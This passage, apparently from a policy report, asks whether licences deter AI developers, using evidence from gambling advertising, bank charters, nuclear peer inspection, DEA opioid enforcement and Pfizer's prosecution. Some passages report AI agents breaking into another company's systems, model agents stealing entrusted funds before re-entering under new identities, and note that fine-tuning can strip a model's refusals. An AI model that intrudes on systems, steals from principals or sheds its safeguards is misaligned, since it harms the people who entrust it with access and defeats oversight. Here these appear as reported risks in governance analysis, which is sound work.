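McGrane, Pryce and colleagues (2024), in *How did the ‘whistle-to-whistle’ ban affect gambling advertising on TV?*, compared 468 live football broadcasts from autumn 2018 with 581 from autumn 2019. Gambling advertisements fell from an average of 5.8 per broadcast to 2.9. After weighting the matches to give both years a similar mix of channels, days and kick-off times, they estimated a reduction of 2.3. Nearly all of it came at half-time, when advertisements fell by about 90%. Companies added about a third of an advertisement per broadcast in the part before the ban took effect, offsetting roughly an eighth of the reduction.

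A companion study, *The association between the 'whistle-to-whistle' ban and the presence of gambling advertising* (McGrane, Pryce and colleagues, 2024), looked for advertisements that had moved elsewhere on television. Its counts, shown below, cover September to November of each year.

| Programmes | Gambling advertisements, 2018 | Gambling advertisements, 2019 | Per programme, 2018 | Per programme, 2019 |
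|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live football | 2,864 | 1,694 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| Other live sport | 7,414 | 3,033 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Live horse racing (exempt) | 1,818 | 2,121 | 13.0 | 15.0 |
| All television | 278,772 | 245,561 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Gambling advertisements around restricted sport fell by 5,551, while those around live racing rose by 303. Even if all the extra racing advertisements had moved from football or cricket, they would account for only about 5% of the reduction. So the ban achieved its aim, and very little of the advertising moved elsewhere on television. But the restricted programmes had carried less than 4% of all gambling advertisements on television in 2018. That share understates how much of the advertising viewers noticed, because a big match has a much larger audience than a late-night repeat. It still suggests that the companies gave up a small part of their advertising, in the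 place where it annoyed the public most.

The industry's own figures look better because they mainly cover the hours and viewers that the ban was meant to protect. Enders Analysis, a research firm, found that viewers' exposure to betting advertisements during live sport before 9 pm fell by 78%, with no shift to evening sport, according to PoliticsHome's *Children unable to see TV betting ads before 9pm watershed*. Children's exposure during the restricted minutes reportedly fell by 97%. ITV's figures for international football tournaments show a smaller fall, from 161 betting advertisements on its channels at the 2018 World Cup to 85 in the group stage of the 2021 European Championship, according to PoliticsHome's *Number of TV betting ads during Euros falls by almost half* (2021).

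Gambling promotion also appears outside the commercial breaks. Researchers at the University of Bristol counted 27,440 gambling messages in one opening weekend of Premier League football, including stadium logos and social media posts. Of those, 13,262 appeared during the period covered by the whistle-to-whistle ban, which doesn't apply to pitchside boards or shirt logos. The University of Bristol's *Gambling Marketing and the Premier League* (2024) concluded that the ban had no meaningful effect on the total. That is hard to establish from these counts, which go back only to 2023, four years after the ban. A change of method between 2023 and 2024 also makes the apparent near-tripling of messages difficult to interpret.

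A second voluntary ban is a clearer test of whether promotion moves elsewhere. From the 2026–27 season, Premier League clubs stopped displaying gambling companies' names on the front of their shirts. According to the Bristol figures in *Premier League shirt ban leaves gambling exposure largely intact* (Gallagher, 2026), removing those logos cut the number of gambling messages during live matches by 10.5%. But gambling logos on sleeves and training kit increased by 362%. *English Soccer Still Inundated by Gambling Ads Despite Jersey Ban* (Jakeman) reports that advertising on sleeves, training kit and electronic boards offset around half of the reduction.

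Football clubs don't hold gambling licences, so fear of losing one can't explain the shirt ban. Jakeman describes something closer to a bargain. The league encouraged clubs to act before the government forced them to, and ministers signalled that in return they would leave shirts out of their gambling reforms. The rule the clubs then wrote still allowed them to sell the same sponsors space on their sleeves.

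#### When the licensing authority asks

The Gambling Commission came closer to using its licensing power in October 2019, when it challenged companies to reform three practices and gave them until the following March to propose how. One was the use of "VIP" schemes, which reward customers who bet heavily. The Commission had found that some schemes encouraged harmful gambling. The industry's new code barred 18- to 24-year-olds, required checks on whether customers could afford their spending, and stopped companies from paying VIP staff according to a customer's losses. The Gambling Commission's *October 2019* (2019), updated after the companies had replied, reports that the Commission accepted the code as a basis for new licence conditions. The Commission judged that the proposals on features of game design, such as the speed of online slot machines, fell "significantly short".

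Here the Commission, which asked for restraint, could also fine companies and revoke their licences, and it got written commitments within six months. But it planned to turn those commitments into enforceable conditions anyway, so the companies gained little by refusing. They also had an interest in helping to write the rules. The case shows that a licensing authority can get companies to act before a rule exists, but perhaps only when they expect the rule to follow.

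Bookmakers may also have had a commercial reason to accept the television ban. If advertising mostly moves customers from one bookmaker to another, a bookmaker that stops advertising alone loses customers, but if they all stop together, they save money. The industry argues that it advertises largely to compete for existing gamblers. Will Prochaska, who campaigns against gambling advertising, told peers in June 2026 that companies also need advertising to replace customers they have ruined. His evidence, in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Social and economic impact of the gambling industry follow-up* (2026), included an estimate that 5% of customers provide 86% of online profits. Another witness estimated that the industry spends about £2 billion a year on advertising.

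*The effect of television advertising on gambling behaviour* (McGrane, Pryce and colleagues, 2026) used the 2022 World Cup as a natural experiment, because ITV's broadcasts carried betting advertisements and the BBC's did not. Evidence to the Lords described a World Cup study in which people watching ITV's matches gambled 16% to 24% more often. If the advertisements increase betting that much, the whistle-to-whistle ban probably cost the companies some revenue, and saving on advertising can't fully explain it.

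Fear of a harsher law explains more of bookmakers' restraint, but that fear has recently weakened. In September 2026 the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) called the partly self-regulatory system insufficient and recommended a comprehensive advertising ban. The government rejected the ban and declined to extend the shirt rule to training kit, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg (2026). It promised to change the law so that it could regulate online gambling advertising, but gave no date. Bookmakers now have less reason to offer further voluntary limits on television or in football, but more reason to offer some online.

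### Banks with valuable charters

Economists have studied banks more closely than any other licensed industry for signs that a valuable licence discourages risk-taking. A bank's licence is called its charter, and the value of that licence is called charter value. American banks have had an unusually strong incentive to take risks. The government insures their deposits, and for decades it charged every bank the same rate, however risky its lending. Shareholders kept the profit when risky loans paid off, but the insurance fund paid depositors if the losses were large enough to make the bank fail.

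Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that growing competition caused the trouble that deposit insurance ran into in the early 1980s, after working well for most of its first fifty years. States had long limited where banks could open branches, and federal rules had capped the interest they paid depositors. As those protections weakened, bank charters lost value, and owners had less to lose by taking big risks.

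The working-paper version describes a sample of 85 large banks from 1970 to 1986. Keeley couldn't observe charter value directly, so he divided each bank's market value by the value of its assets in its accounts. A bank that investors consider worth more than its accounts suggest probably has a valuable charter. He found that this ratio fell when states relaxed their branching laws. Banks with higher ratios had more capital, meaning shareholders' money made up a larger share of their value. They also paid less interest on very large deposits. Deposit insurance didn't fully cover those deposits, so depositors demanded more interest from banks they considered likely to fail.

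Part of the capital result may be arithmetic. Suppose a bank's accounts show $100 million of assets and $94 million of debts, leaving shareholders $6 million, or 6% of assets. If the charter is worth another $4 million, the market values the shareholders' stake at $10 million out of $104 million, or 9.6%. The bank looks much better capitalised, even though its managers have not become more cautious. The interest rates are stronger evidence, since they reflect what people with money at risk thought of each bank. But a large depositor might trust a bank because its charter adds a cushion, not because it lends more carefully.

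Keeley's own theory covered a single period, as did an earlier version by Alan Marcus, according to *Closure Rules, Market Power*. Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz modelled a bank that makes the same choice year after year, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000). Each year the bank can lend prudently for a safe return, or gamble on loans that pay more if they succeed and close the bank if they fail. Leaving aside a year's discounting, it lends prudently if

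extra profit expected from gambling this year < probability that the gamble fails × charter value.

This is the same rule as G < q × V for an AI licence. Suppose a gamble has a 20% chance of making a bank fail. If competition cuts the bank's annual profit from $10 million to $4 million, the charter's value at a 10% discount rate falls from $100 million to $40 million. The extra profit needed to make the gamble tempting falls from $20 million to $8 million.

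Regulators usually respond by requiring owners to put up more capital, so that they have more of their own money to lose. Hellmann and colleagues pointed out that this also lowers future profits, because capital is expensive, and so makes the charter less valuable. In their model, a regulator could prevent gambling at lower cost by combining capital requirements with a cap on the interest banks pay on deposits. Savers would then pay for the bank's good behaviour by earning less interest, much as critics complain that customers would pay for good behaviour under AI licences. The paper proves results about a model and doesn't measure how real banks behave.

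Later research has made the link look much less dependable. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued in 2005 that a bank with little competition charges its borrowers more, pushing them into riskier projects. The extra defaults might then outweigh the bank's own caution. Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan (1998) studied the same kind of branching reform that Keeley had used and found that banks' loan losses fell sharply after states allowed branching, probably because better-run banks took business from worse ones. This suggests that competition can make lending safer overall, though it doesn't contradict Keeley's finding about charter values.

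The 2008 financial crisis also counts against the theory. In the years before it, investors valued the largest American banks at around twice their book value, so the banks had a great deal to lose, yet several of them needed a government rescue. Either their managers hadn't recognised the danger in their mortgage investments, or they expected the rescue.

On balance, the studies suggest that owners with something to lose tend to be more careful about risks they recognise and whose losses they expect to bear. The studies don't directly test whether fear of the regulator makes owners careful, because a bank that takes big risks and loses can run out of money and close even if nobody broke a rule.

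### Nuclear operators policing each other

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, happened at one company's plant but frightened every American nuclear operator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued no new operating licences for most of a year, and the plant's undamaged reactor stayed shut until 1985. Before the end of 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a reactor joined.

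Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works. The title refers to nuclear operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could finish the industry. Every year or two, INPO sends a team to each plant that includes experienced staff from rival companies. The team watches operators at work, compares the plant with the best practice elsewhere, and grades it. The grades are kept from the public but shown to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant sits among peers who know about it and think he is endangering their business. The operators' mutual insurer also charges more for plants with poor grades.

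The operators also have a financial stake in one another's safety. Since 1975, federal law has required all of them to contribute if an accident at any one plant costs more than its private insurance covers.

Peer pressure had limits even here. INPO criticised the management of Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed its criticisms on the company's board, and the chief executive and the president soon left. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the NRC's backing. INPO could describe a company's problems in far more detail than a government inspector could, but the company could ignore it until someone with legal power stepped in.

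Safety did improve. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Over roughly the same period, plants' output rose from under 60% of their maximum to around 90%.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. The inspection reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether plants with bad grades later improved. Operators also had a financial reason to run safely, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut and a plant that avoids emergencies runs for more of the year. Catherine Hausman (2014) found that safety did not get worse, and improved on some measures, when states later forced utilities to sell reactors to companies that kept the profit from each extra hour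 of operation.

A near miss in Ohio shows that a licensed operator can still put output ahead of safety. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only an inner lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water. A few months earlier, the owner had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection so that it could generate electricity for a few more weeks. It did so even though it had a valuable licence, belonged to INPO and knew that an accident would ruin its competitors as well as itself.

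#### Why hostages need an inspector

The nuclear case shows how a shared threat differs from a threat to one company's licence. Suppose ten companies would each lose $20 billion under a harsh new law, and misconduct by one of them raises the chance of that law by five percentage points. The expected loss is $1 billion for the company responsible and $9 billion for the other nine combined. Fear of the law will therefore deter the company only from misconduct worth less than $1 billion to it, even though the industry's expected loss is $10 billion. In the earlier example, the threat to a company's own licence deterred breaches worth up to $20 billion. These figures are invented, but in any industry with ten equal firms, the total expected loss would be ten times the responsible company's share.

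The other nine companies would happily pay for an inspector, which is roughly what the nuclear operators did. DISCUS and the British gambling industry wrote codes but sent nobody to inspect their members. They hardly needed to, because anyone watching television could see whether a member was following the code. The public cannot check a reactor's maintenance records or an AI company's training run that way.

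### How AI developers compare

Licensed sellers held back longest where outsiders could see a breach. Outsiders can see breaches in an AI developer's advertising, its published models and, to some extent, the safeguards that customers encounter, but not in its training, its security or its staff's use of unreleased models. In those less visible areas, a developer resembles a bank choosing its loans, and the banking evidence gives little reason to trust it.

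Competitors outside the restriction did the most to weaken it. The distillers had been losing customers to beer for years before Seagram abandoned the restriction. An American licence holder would likewise face competition from foreign developers and open-weight models. Anthropic's reason for loosening its safety commitments, that competitors were pressing ahead, is very close to Seagram's reasoning in 1995. A compulsory licence would solve this problem among American companies, but they could still lose customers to competitors it didn't cover, as distillers would have under a rule that covered whisky and left out beer.

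Nuclear operators could share what they knew more easily than AI developers can. In 1979 most American electricity companies had a regional monopoly and charged prices set by the state, so one company lost nothing by teaching another how to run a reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and some of what an inspector from a rival would learn is very valuable. They could hire independent inspectors instead, although those inspectors would know less about the newest systems. One advantage developers have over the utilities is that there are so few of them that each bears a larger share of the damage from a law it provokes.

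AI companies are also more exposed to one another's mistakes than they were a few years ago. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, any law passed in response would have bound its rivals too. But the shared threat of legislation restrains companies only while lawmakers seem likely to act. Distillers gave up their voluntary advertising ban soon after the Supreme Court made a statutory ban unlikely, and the American bills for halting dangerous models may never pass.

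Whether sellers hold back also depends on what it costs them. British bookmakers gave up only a small share of their television advertisements, and nuclear operators found that careful plants made more money. Some AI safety work, such as making a model follow instructions reliably, is also cheap or profitable. But delaying a leading model for three months cost $2.5 billion in the earlier example, and Davis-Besse's owner took a serious risk for much less money.

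AI developers have more to lose than almost any earlier licensed industry, which is one condition for licensing to restrain them. But when a bank becomes insolvent, officials have little choice about closing it and ending its charter. An AI developer that broke its licence conditions would usually still be rich, popular and useful to the government, and it would lose its licence only if an official decided to revoke it.

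## Is the threat of losing the licence believable?

A licence restrains its holder only if the holder believes the regulator would revoke it. In the base example, a $100 billion licence deterred breaches worth up to $20 billion because the regulator revoked it in 40% of detected cases. If the company thinks the chance of revocation after detection is only 2%, q falls from 20% to 1%, and the licence deters only breaches worth up to $1 billion. It would have to be worth $2 trillion to deter as much as before.

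Companies judge how likely they are to lose a licence partly by watching how officials treat other companies. Twice in the American drug industry, officials had the power to shut very large companies out of an important business, but the companies had good reason to doubt that officials would use it.

### Opioid distributors

Any company that makes, ships or dispenses controlled drugs in the United States must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which can suspend or revoke the registration. The registration is in effect a licence, because a distributor can't legally ship oxycodone without it.

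Between 2006 and 2012, American pharmacies received 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills, according to DEA records reported by Mulvihill and Perrone (2019). Yearly shipments rose from 8.4 billion to 12.6 billion pills while overdose deaths climbed, and six companies distributed 75% of the total, according to Conduit Street's *DEA Data* (2019). McKesson, the largest distributor, handled 14.1 billion pills (CNN, 2019). The total passed 100 billion by the end of 2014, so shipments still averaged about 12 billion pills a year in 2013 and 2014.

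The DEA had two main ways to take a registration away. An immediate suspension order stops the business at once. An order to show cause starts proceedings that can end in revocation, but the company may keep trading until the head of the DEA makes a final decision. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) counted both types of order for each fiscal year. The figures include doctors and pharmacies as well as distributors.

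| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

The DEA issued fewer suspension orders in the five years from 2013 to 2017 than in 2012 alone. But this drop can't explain why shipments grew by half between 2006 and 2012, because the orders were becoming more common for most of that time. Many of the orders were against small businesses. Of the 142 issued from 2010 to 2012, 65 were in Florida, where the DEA ran two large operations against "pill mills", clinics that prescribed opioids to almost anyone who paid. A national distributor that saw dozens of these clinics close might not have concluded that it would be next.

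In February 2012 the DEA suspended the registration of a distribution centre owned by Cardinal Health, one of the three largest distributors. A federal judge blocked the order because the government hadn't shown that the company posed an imminent threat. Later that month, after seeing the rest of the evidence, he let it take effect. The DEA won, but the judge criticised its preparation, and an official who worked on the case told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that suspension orders slowed down afterwards.

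The DEA gave other reasons for the decline, including fewer prescriptions, more voluntary surrenders and the priority given to criminal investigations. It had also begun to pursue cases against distributors and pharmacies, which took more work than cases against doctors. Its investigators and lawyers got on so badly that a former acting head of the agency called the relationship "toxic", and some investigators stopped sending cases to the lawyers.

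In April 2016, Congress raised the standard for a suspension order by requiring the DEA to show a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that someone would die, suffer serious harm or abuse a drug. The number of orders had already fallen to five in 2015, before the law that critics often blame for the collapse in enforcement. The law could still matter, because the former acting head said that harm from a year earlier could no longer support a suspension order. Several American proposals for halting AI models also depend on an "imminent" risk, and an agency that took a year to investigate a developer would have the same difficulty.

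The number of orders to show cause recovered after 2014, but the process was slow. The head of the DEA took 302 days on average to decide a case after a judge's recommendation. A company whose registration the DEA had revoked could apply for another the next day. In one case, investigators who had spent years on a revocation were too "worn out" to fight the new application. If AI licensing cases moved as slowly, a developer could release a model, break its licence conditions and replace the model with a better one before anyone decided whether to revoke the licence.

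The DEA was also poorly placed to catch breaches. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to report suspicious orders, but its central database contained reports from only eight. And it was awkward for the DEA to close a company for selling drugs that the agency had allowed others to make. It had approved much of the growth by raising the national production quota for oxycodone from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013.

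The large distributors did face penalties. McKesson paid about $13 million in 2008 over suspicious orders it had failed to report. In 2017 it paid $150 million for similar failures and agreed to stop selling controlled drugs from warehouses in four states for several years. It stayed in business throughout and could supply customers from its other warehouses.

### Pfizer's convicted subsidiary

The DEA's weakness came partly from poor organisation. In Pfizer's case, officials had the evidence but decided the penalty was too large to use.

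In September 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion for illegally promoting several medicines. The Justice Department called it the largest health care fraud settlement in its history. The settlement included a $1.195 billion criminal fine for marketing Bextra, an anti-inflammatory drug, for uses the FDA had not approved. Another $1 billion settled civil claims, including allegations that Pfizer had paid kickbacks to doctors and other health care providers, according to JURIST's *Pfizer settles health care fraud suit for record $2.3 billion* (2009).

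Conviction for a major health care fraud bars a company from Medicare and Medicaid, the federal programmes that pay for the care of older and poorer Americans. Exclusion would have covered every Pfizer product. In a CNN investigation that Life Extension Magazine reprinted, prosecutors said excluding Pfizer would probably have led to the company's collapse. Patients would have lost access to medicines, and innocent employees would have lost their jobs. Lewis Morris, the health department's chief lawyer for such cases, said officials had to ask whether excluding the company would harm their own patients.

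So the prosecutors charged Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., a subsidiary four levels below Pfizer in the chain of ownership. CNN found that it was a shell company that had never sold a pill. The subsidiary pleaded guilty and was excluded from the federal programmes, while Pfizer kept its access to them.

Techdirt's *How Pfizer And The US Gov't Set Up A Fake Subsidiary* reports that the subsidiary was created the same day Pfizer and federal officials agreed it would plead guilty. That agreement seems to belong to an earlier kickback case, in which a Pharmacia & Upjohn subsidiary paid $19.68 million and accepted permanent exclusion, according to Drug Topics' *Latebreakers*. If both cases involved the same subsidiary, the 2009 conviction excluded a company that the government had already permanently excluded.

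Pfizer's $2.3 billion fine was roughly two and a half weeks of revenue, based on its 2008 sales of about $48 billion. Morris later said that companies may treat fines as "a cost of doing business" as long as fraud earns them more than it costs, and Law Journal Newsletters (2011) reported that he worried some had become too big to fire. By 2012 Pfizer had signed three agreements with the health department meant to prevent future fraud, according to *Drugmakers have paid $8 billion in fraud fines*.

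Congress had presumably made exclusion automatic so that companies could be sure of it, but prosecutors avoided convicting the company whose exclusion would have mattered. An AI law that required revocation after any serious breach could fail in the same way, because officials who didn't want to shut down a developer would decline to find the breach serious. The law would also have to attach the licence to the whole corporate group. Otherwise a developer could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary and lose only that subsidiary's licence.

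### What makes an AI company hard to stop

Pfizer was hard to exclude because patients needed drugs on which it held patents. AI developers have no such monopoly. A business that uses one company's model to answer customers can often switch to a competitor's within weeks, though it may have to rewrite and retest its software. The main obstacle is that competitors might not have enough spare chips to serve a leading developer's customers. But after a revocation, the data centres that had run the developer's models could rent their chips to a competitor. Customers' dependence therefore weakens the threat less than it did for Pfizer, unless an important service such as a hospital system is built around one model.

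Government contracts can make the threat of revocation more or less believable. If agencies can replace a developer's models, the contracts strengthen deterrence, because the government can cancel them without shutting anything down for the public. But a military or intelligence agency that relies on a model nobody else can supply will probably argue against revocation. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in March 2026 and the order that made the company switch off two models that June suggest that officials are willing to act against a leading developer. However, neither action was a penalty for breaching a known licence condition, so they don't show companies how to avoid similar action.

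Anthropic's computing commitments raise the cost of losing a licence, because the company would still owe most of the money. If it couldn't pay, the owners of the data centres and their lenders would lose money too, so they too would have reason to oppose revocation.

Shareholders have the same effect on a larger scale. Anthropic ended its first day of trading in November 2026 worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. The month before, Common Dreams had warned that once pension and index funds held the shares for tens of millions of households, a "vast investor constituency" would fight any attempt to slow development. Even so, a high share price gives executives an early warning, because it would fall as soon as investors thought revocation likely, long before the regulator decided.

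If revocation destroyed a tenth of that $1.75 trillion, the licence would be worth $175 billion. With a 2% chance of revocation after detection, the threat of losing it would deter only breaches worth up to $1.75 billion. To deter breaches worth up to $20 billion, as in the base example, the company would have to believe the chance was about 23%. A licence becomes more valuable as the company grows, but this strengthens deterrence only if officials' willingness to revoke falls more slowly than the value rises. The drug cases suggest that this willingness falls quickly once a company is large enough for its failure to hurt people who did nothing wrong.

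### A prize larger than the licence

A developer might break the conditions even when it expects to lose its licence, if it thinks the breach would gain it something worth more than the licence. Many people in the industry expect that the first company to build AI that outperforms human experts will gain a lasting commercial lead.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this race with three developers who each decide how much of their computing to spend on making models more capable. Faster research helps a developer finish earlier, which improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the chance of a catastrophe that ruins all three. Each developer bears only a third of the danger its speed adds but gets all of the improvement in its own odds of winning.

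In the main version, developers finish in 18 months if they race and in 69 months under a rule that binds all of them. A racing developer would accept another month's delay only if it reduced the hazard 33 times as much as the three developers would require if they decided together. Most of this gap comes from the prize. These numbers depend on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25%, the multiple drops from 33 to about 7, so the pressure to race is weaker but still strong.

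Gan's model has no licence in it, but it can supply the odds for an example that does. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, against one time in three if all three finish together. Suppose the prize is worth $1 trillion, the licence is worth $100 billion without it, and skipping a required test would gain the developer a year. If it complies, it can expect $100 billion plus a third of $1 trillion, or $433 billion. What it can expect from cheating depends on whether revocation also takes away the prize:

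- If it needs the licence to collect the prize, cheating is worth (1 − q) × ($100 billion + $550 billion). Complying pays better once q exceeds one third.
- If it can keep the prize without the licence, cheating is worth at least $550 billion, even if revocation is certain. No licence worth $100 billion can deter it.

A developer could keep the prize after losing its licence if it could profit from using the model internally or abroad, or if the government depended on the model too much to switch it off. Otherwise, a larger prize strengthens both the temptation to break the rules and the threat of revocation, because the regulator can take the prize away.

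If every developer's licence included a speed limit, no developer would fall behind by complying. But Gan points out that a developer that secretly broke the limit would still improve its chances of winning, and the more faithfully its rivals complied, the more it would gain. By the model's formula, a developer that took 18 months while two others took 69 would win about 96% of the time. In the example above, q would then have to exceed about 59% even if revocation took away the prize. This calculation leaves out the risk of catastrophe, and hiding such a large research programme for 18 months would be difficult. Even so, the result suggests that a speed limit needs closer inspection than most licence conditions.

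The prize in this example is separate from the licence, but a licence or reputation can also create temptation by itself. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies an AI agent that earns fees by handling other people's money. A better reputation brings the agent more business, which gives it more future fees to lose. It also puts more money within reach at any moment, which the agent could steal before starting again under a new name. The paper gives conditions under which the second effect is stronger, so that temptation grows with reputation. Even then, the most reputable agents won't necessarily steal, because the temptation may still be too weak.

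This setting is very different from licensing, because the agents work in online markets where a new identity is easy to get, whereas a frontier developer has known owners, thousands of employees and enormous data centres. But identities in the drug industry were surprisingly close to replaceable. Pfizer had a subsidiary it could do without, and doctors could apply for new DEA registrations the day after losing the old ones. Gatta and colleagues also find that misconduct becomes more attractive when the wrongdoer keeps more of its standing afterwards. This is another reason to bar the affiliates and successors of a company that has lost its licence from simply applying for a new one.

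A more valuable AI licence can also raise the gain from a breach. A developer with a billion users earns more from a product that breaks the rules than a developer with a million users does. If the licence's value (V) and the gain from a breach (G) both grow tenfold, the threat of losing the licence deters breaches no better than before.

### Could a developer move abroad?

A company can also make revocation less likely by threatening to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, though he withdrew the remark within days.

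Leaving the United States would be much harder. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could use existing export controls to stop a developer from moving its chips, and emergency economic powers to freeze the money and other assets it would need. Neither requires a vote in Congress. Smuggling the chips out would be difficult because a frontier developer would have to move millions, and smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time. The developer could abandon its chips and start again abroad, but Washington could press chipmakers not to supply it, and banks that want to do business in America would refuse to serve it.

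The argument is convincing for a sudden departure but less so for a gradual one, in which a company builds its next data centres in the Gulf or Europe and slowly moves its work there. Redwood Research, however, expects the government to resist a gradual move too. The emergency powers also require an unusual threat from abroad, and a company could ask a court to decide whether its move to an allied country counts as such a threat.

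Redwood Research expects the government to block a developer's departure because officials of both parties consider leadership in AI essential to national security. Officials who think that will also hesitate to close a leading developer by revoking its licence. A company doesn't need to threaten to leave if it can argue that revocation would give the lead to China. The threat to leave is more serious in smaller countries, where a developer can withdraw its service and lose only a few per cent of its revenue.

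### Penalties a regulator might use

If the threat of revocation is too severe to be believable, a regulator can use milder penalties more often. How well these deter a company depends on how much they cost it and how willing officials are to impose them. The table again assumes a company with $10 billion of yearly profit and a 50% chance of detection. The chances that officials would impose each penalty are guesses.

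| Penalty | Cost to the company | Chance of use after detection | Largest breach deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of the company's licence | $100 billion | 2% | $1 billion |
| Suspension of one model for 90 days | $1.2 billion | 60% | $370 million |
| Ban on new releases for one year | $10 billion | 50% | $2.5 billion |
| Ban on new releases until the regulator lifts it | $87 billion | 20% | $8.7 billion |

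The second row assumes that the suspended model earns half the company's profit. The one-year ban costs a total of one year's profit, as customers switch to other companies' newer models. Under the open-ended ban, the existing models earn $10 billion in the first year, $5 billion in the second and nothing after that. Those earnings are worth about $13 billion today, instead of $100 billion.

Suspending one model is the easiest penalty to impose, because customers can usually go back to the company's previous model. For the same reason, the company loses little. Suspending McKesson's warehouses had the same weakness. But suspending a model is the right penalty when the danger lies in a particular model that people are already using.

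A ban on new releases would hurt the company far more than its customers, who would lose little at first. They would keep their existing services when the ban began, so officials would not face the choice that prosecutors faced over Pfizer. If the ban became permanent, customers would have a year or two to move. The ban would also deny the company most of the gain from racing, if that gain depended on selling the next model. Carpenter and Ezell's argument about repeated drug approvals relies on the same condition. They add that good standing with the regulator can shorten the wait for approval. A regulator could therefore punish misconduct by delaying approval without announcing a ban, though a company would find it hard to challenge an unannounced penalty.

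The open-ended ban does best in the table only because officials are assumed to use it after 20% of detected breaches. But it would deter more than revocation even if they used it after 3%. Its main difficulties are practical. The company would have to go on issuing security fixes, and it would be tempted to describe a more capable model as a security fix. The ban would not remove a dangerous model already on sale or stop the developer from using new models itself. Competitors would gain customers, so they might press the regulator to keep the ban in place after the problem was fixed.

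Graduated penalties also need to become more severe when a company reoffends. Pfizer's repeated agreements and McKesson's two settlements were graduated in a sense, but neither company lost its main business. A law could set the next penalty in advance, for example a one-year release ban for a second serious breach within three years. The Pfizer case suggests that each automatic penalty should be small enough that officials will let it take effect.

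Penalties for individuals avoid the problem of size. The health department turned to them in 2008, when it barred three executives of Purdue Frederick, the maker of OxyContin, from federal programmes. They had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as the officers responsible for preventing misleading claims about the drug. Their exclusion did not cause any patient to lose a medicine. In 2012 an appeals court agreed that the department could exclude them but told it to justify the 12-year length. Common Dreams proposes personal liability for AI directors and managers that neither their company nor its insurers could pay for them. That would worry an executive who expected the company to survive any penalty, though it might also discourage careful people from taking the job.

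Revocation is more believable if other companies can serve the licence holder's customers. Armstrong, introducing an interview with Morris in *Pharmaceutical Executive*, expected the government to make offending drug companies give up their exclusive rights to a product, which would let other manufacturers supply it. An AI licence could require each holder to keep a tested plan for moving its customers to competitors and renting out its data centres, much as American regulators make large banks plan for their own failure. If such a plan raised the chance of revocation from 2% to 10%, the $100 billion licence would deter breaches worth up to $5 billion instead of $1 billion.

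## How copying and modification change enforcement

Revoking a developer's licence takes a model out of use only if nobody else has the weights, because downloaded copies keep working.

Drug regulators rarely have this problem. Carpenter and Ezell asked which features of the drug industry make approval enforceable and how far AI shares them.

### What a regulator has to be able to see

To approve products one at a time, a regulator must know what each product is and who makes it, have tests that measure its danger, notice when someone is developing a new one, and be able to stop people who skip approval. The table applies these conditions separately to models that stay on a developer's servers and to models that anyone can download.

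| What the regulator needs | Medicines | Model on its developer's servers | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | Yes, a registered molecule | Mostly, although updates are frequent | No, because anyone can alter it |
| Known firms | Yes | Yes, a few large developers | Only the original developer |
| Usable tests | Yes, for most known side effects | Partly | Partly, and results may not fit altered copies |
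| Visible development | Yes, in supervised trials | Yes, for large training runs | Hardly, since fine-tuning needs little hardware |
| Control of unapproved activity | Fairly good | Good while the weights stay secret | Poor |

Every tablet of an approved drug contains the same molecule. A regulator could identify an approved model file just as exactly by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, even if the model behaves exactly as before. A little fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals while barely changing most of its weights. So neither the hash nor a close resemblance to the approved file shows whether the model in use is safe. Carpenter and Ezell add that people can change what a model can do without changing its weights, by building software around it.

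Modification also makes evidence gathered after approval less useful. The FDA can pool evidence from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. If thousands of people run thousands of variants of a model, regulators may learn little about the others from an accident with one of them.

The companies that train frontier models are well known. Carpenter and Ezell think that high costs could keep their number small, but that it could grow if training gets cheaper or if small organisations can substantially improve existing models. A company that deploys someone else's model may not know enough about it to test it properly.

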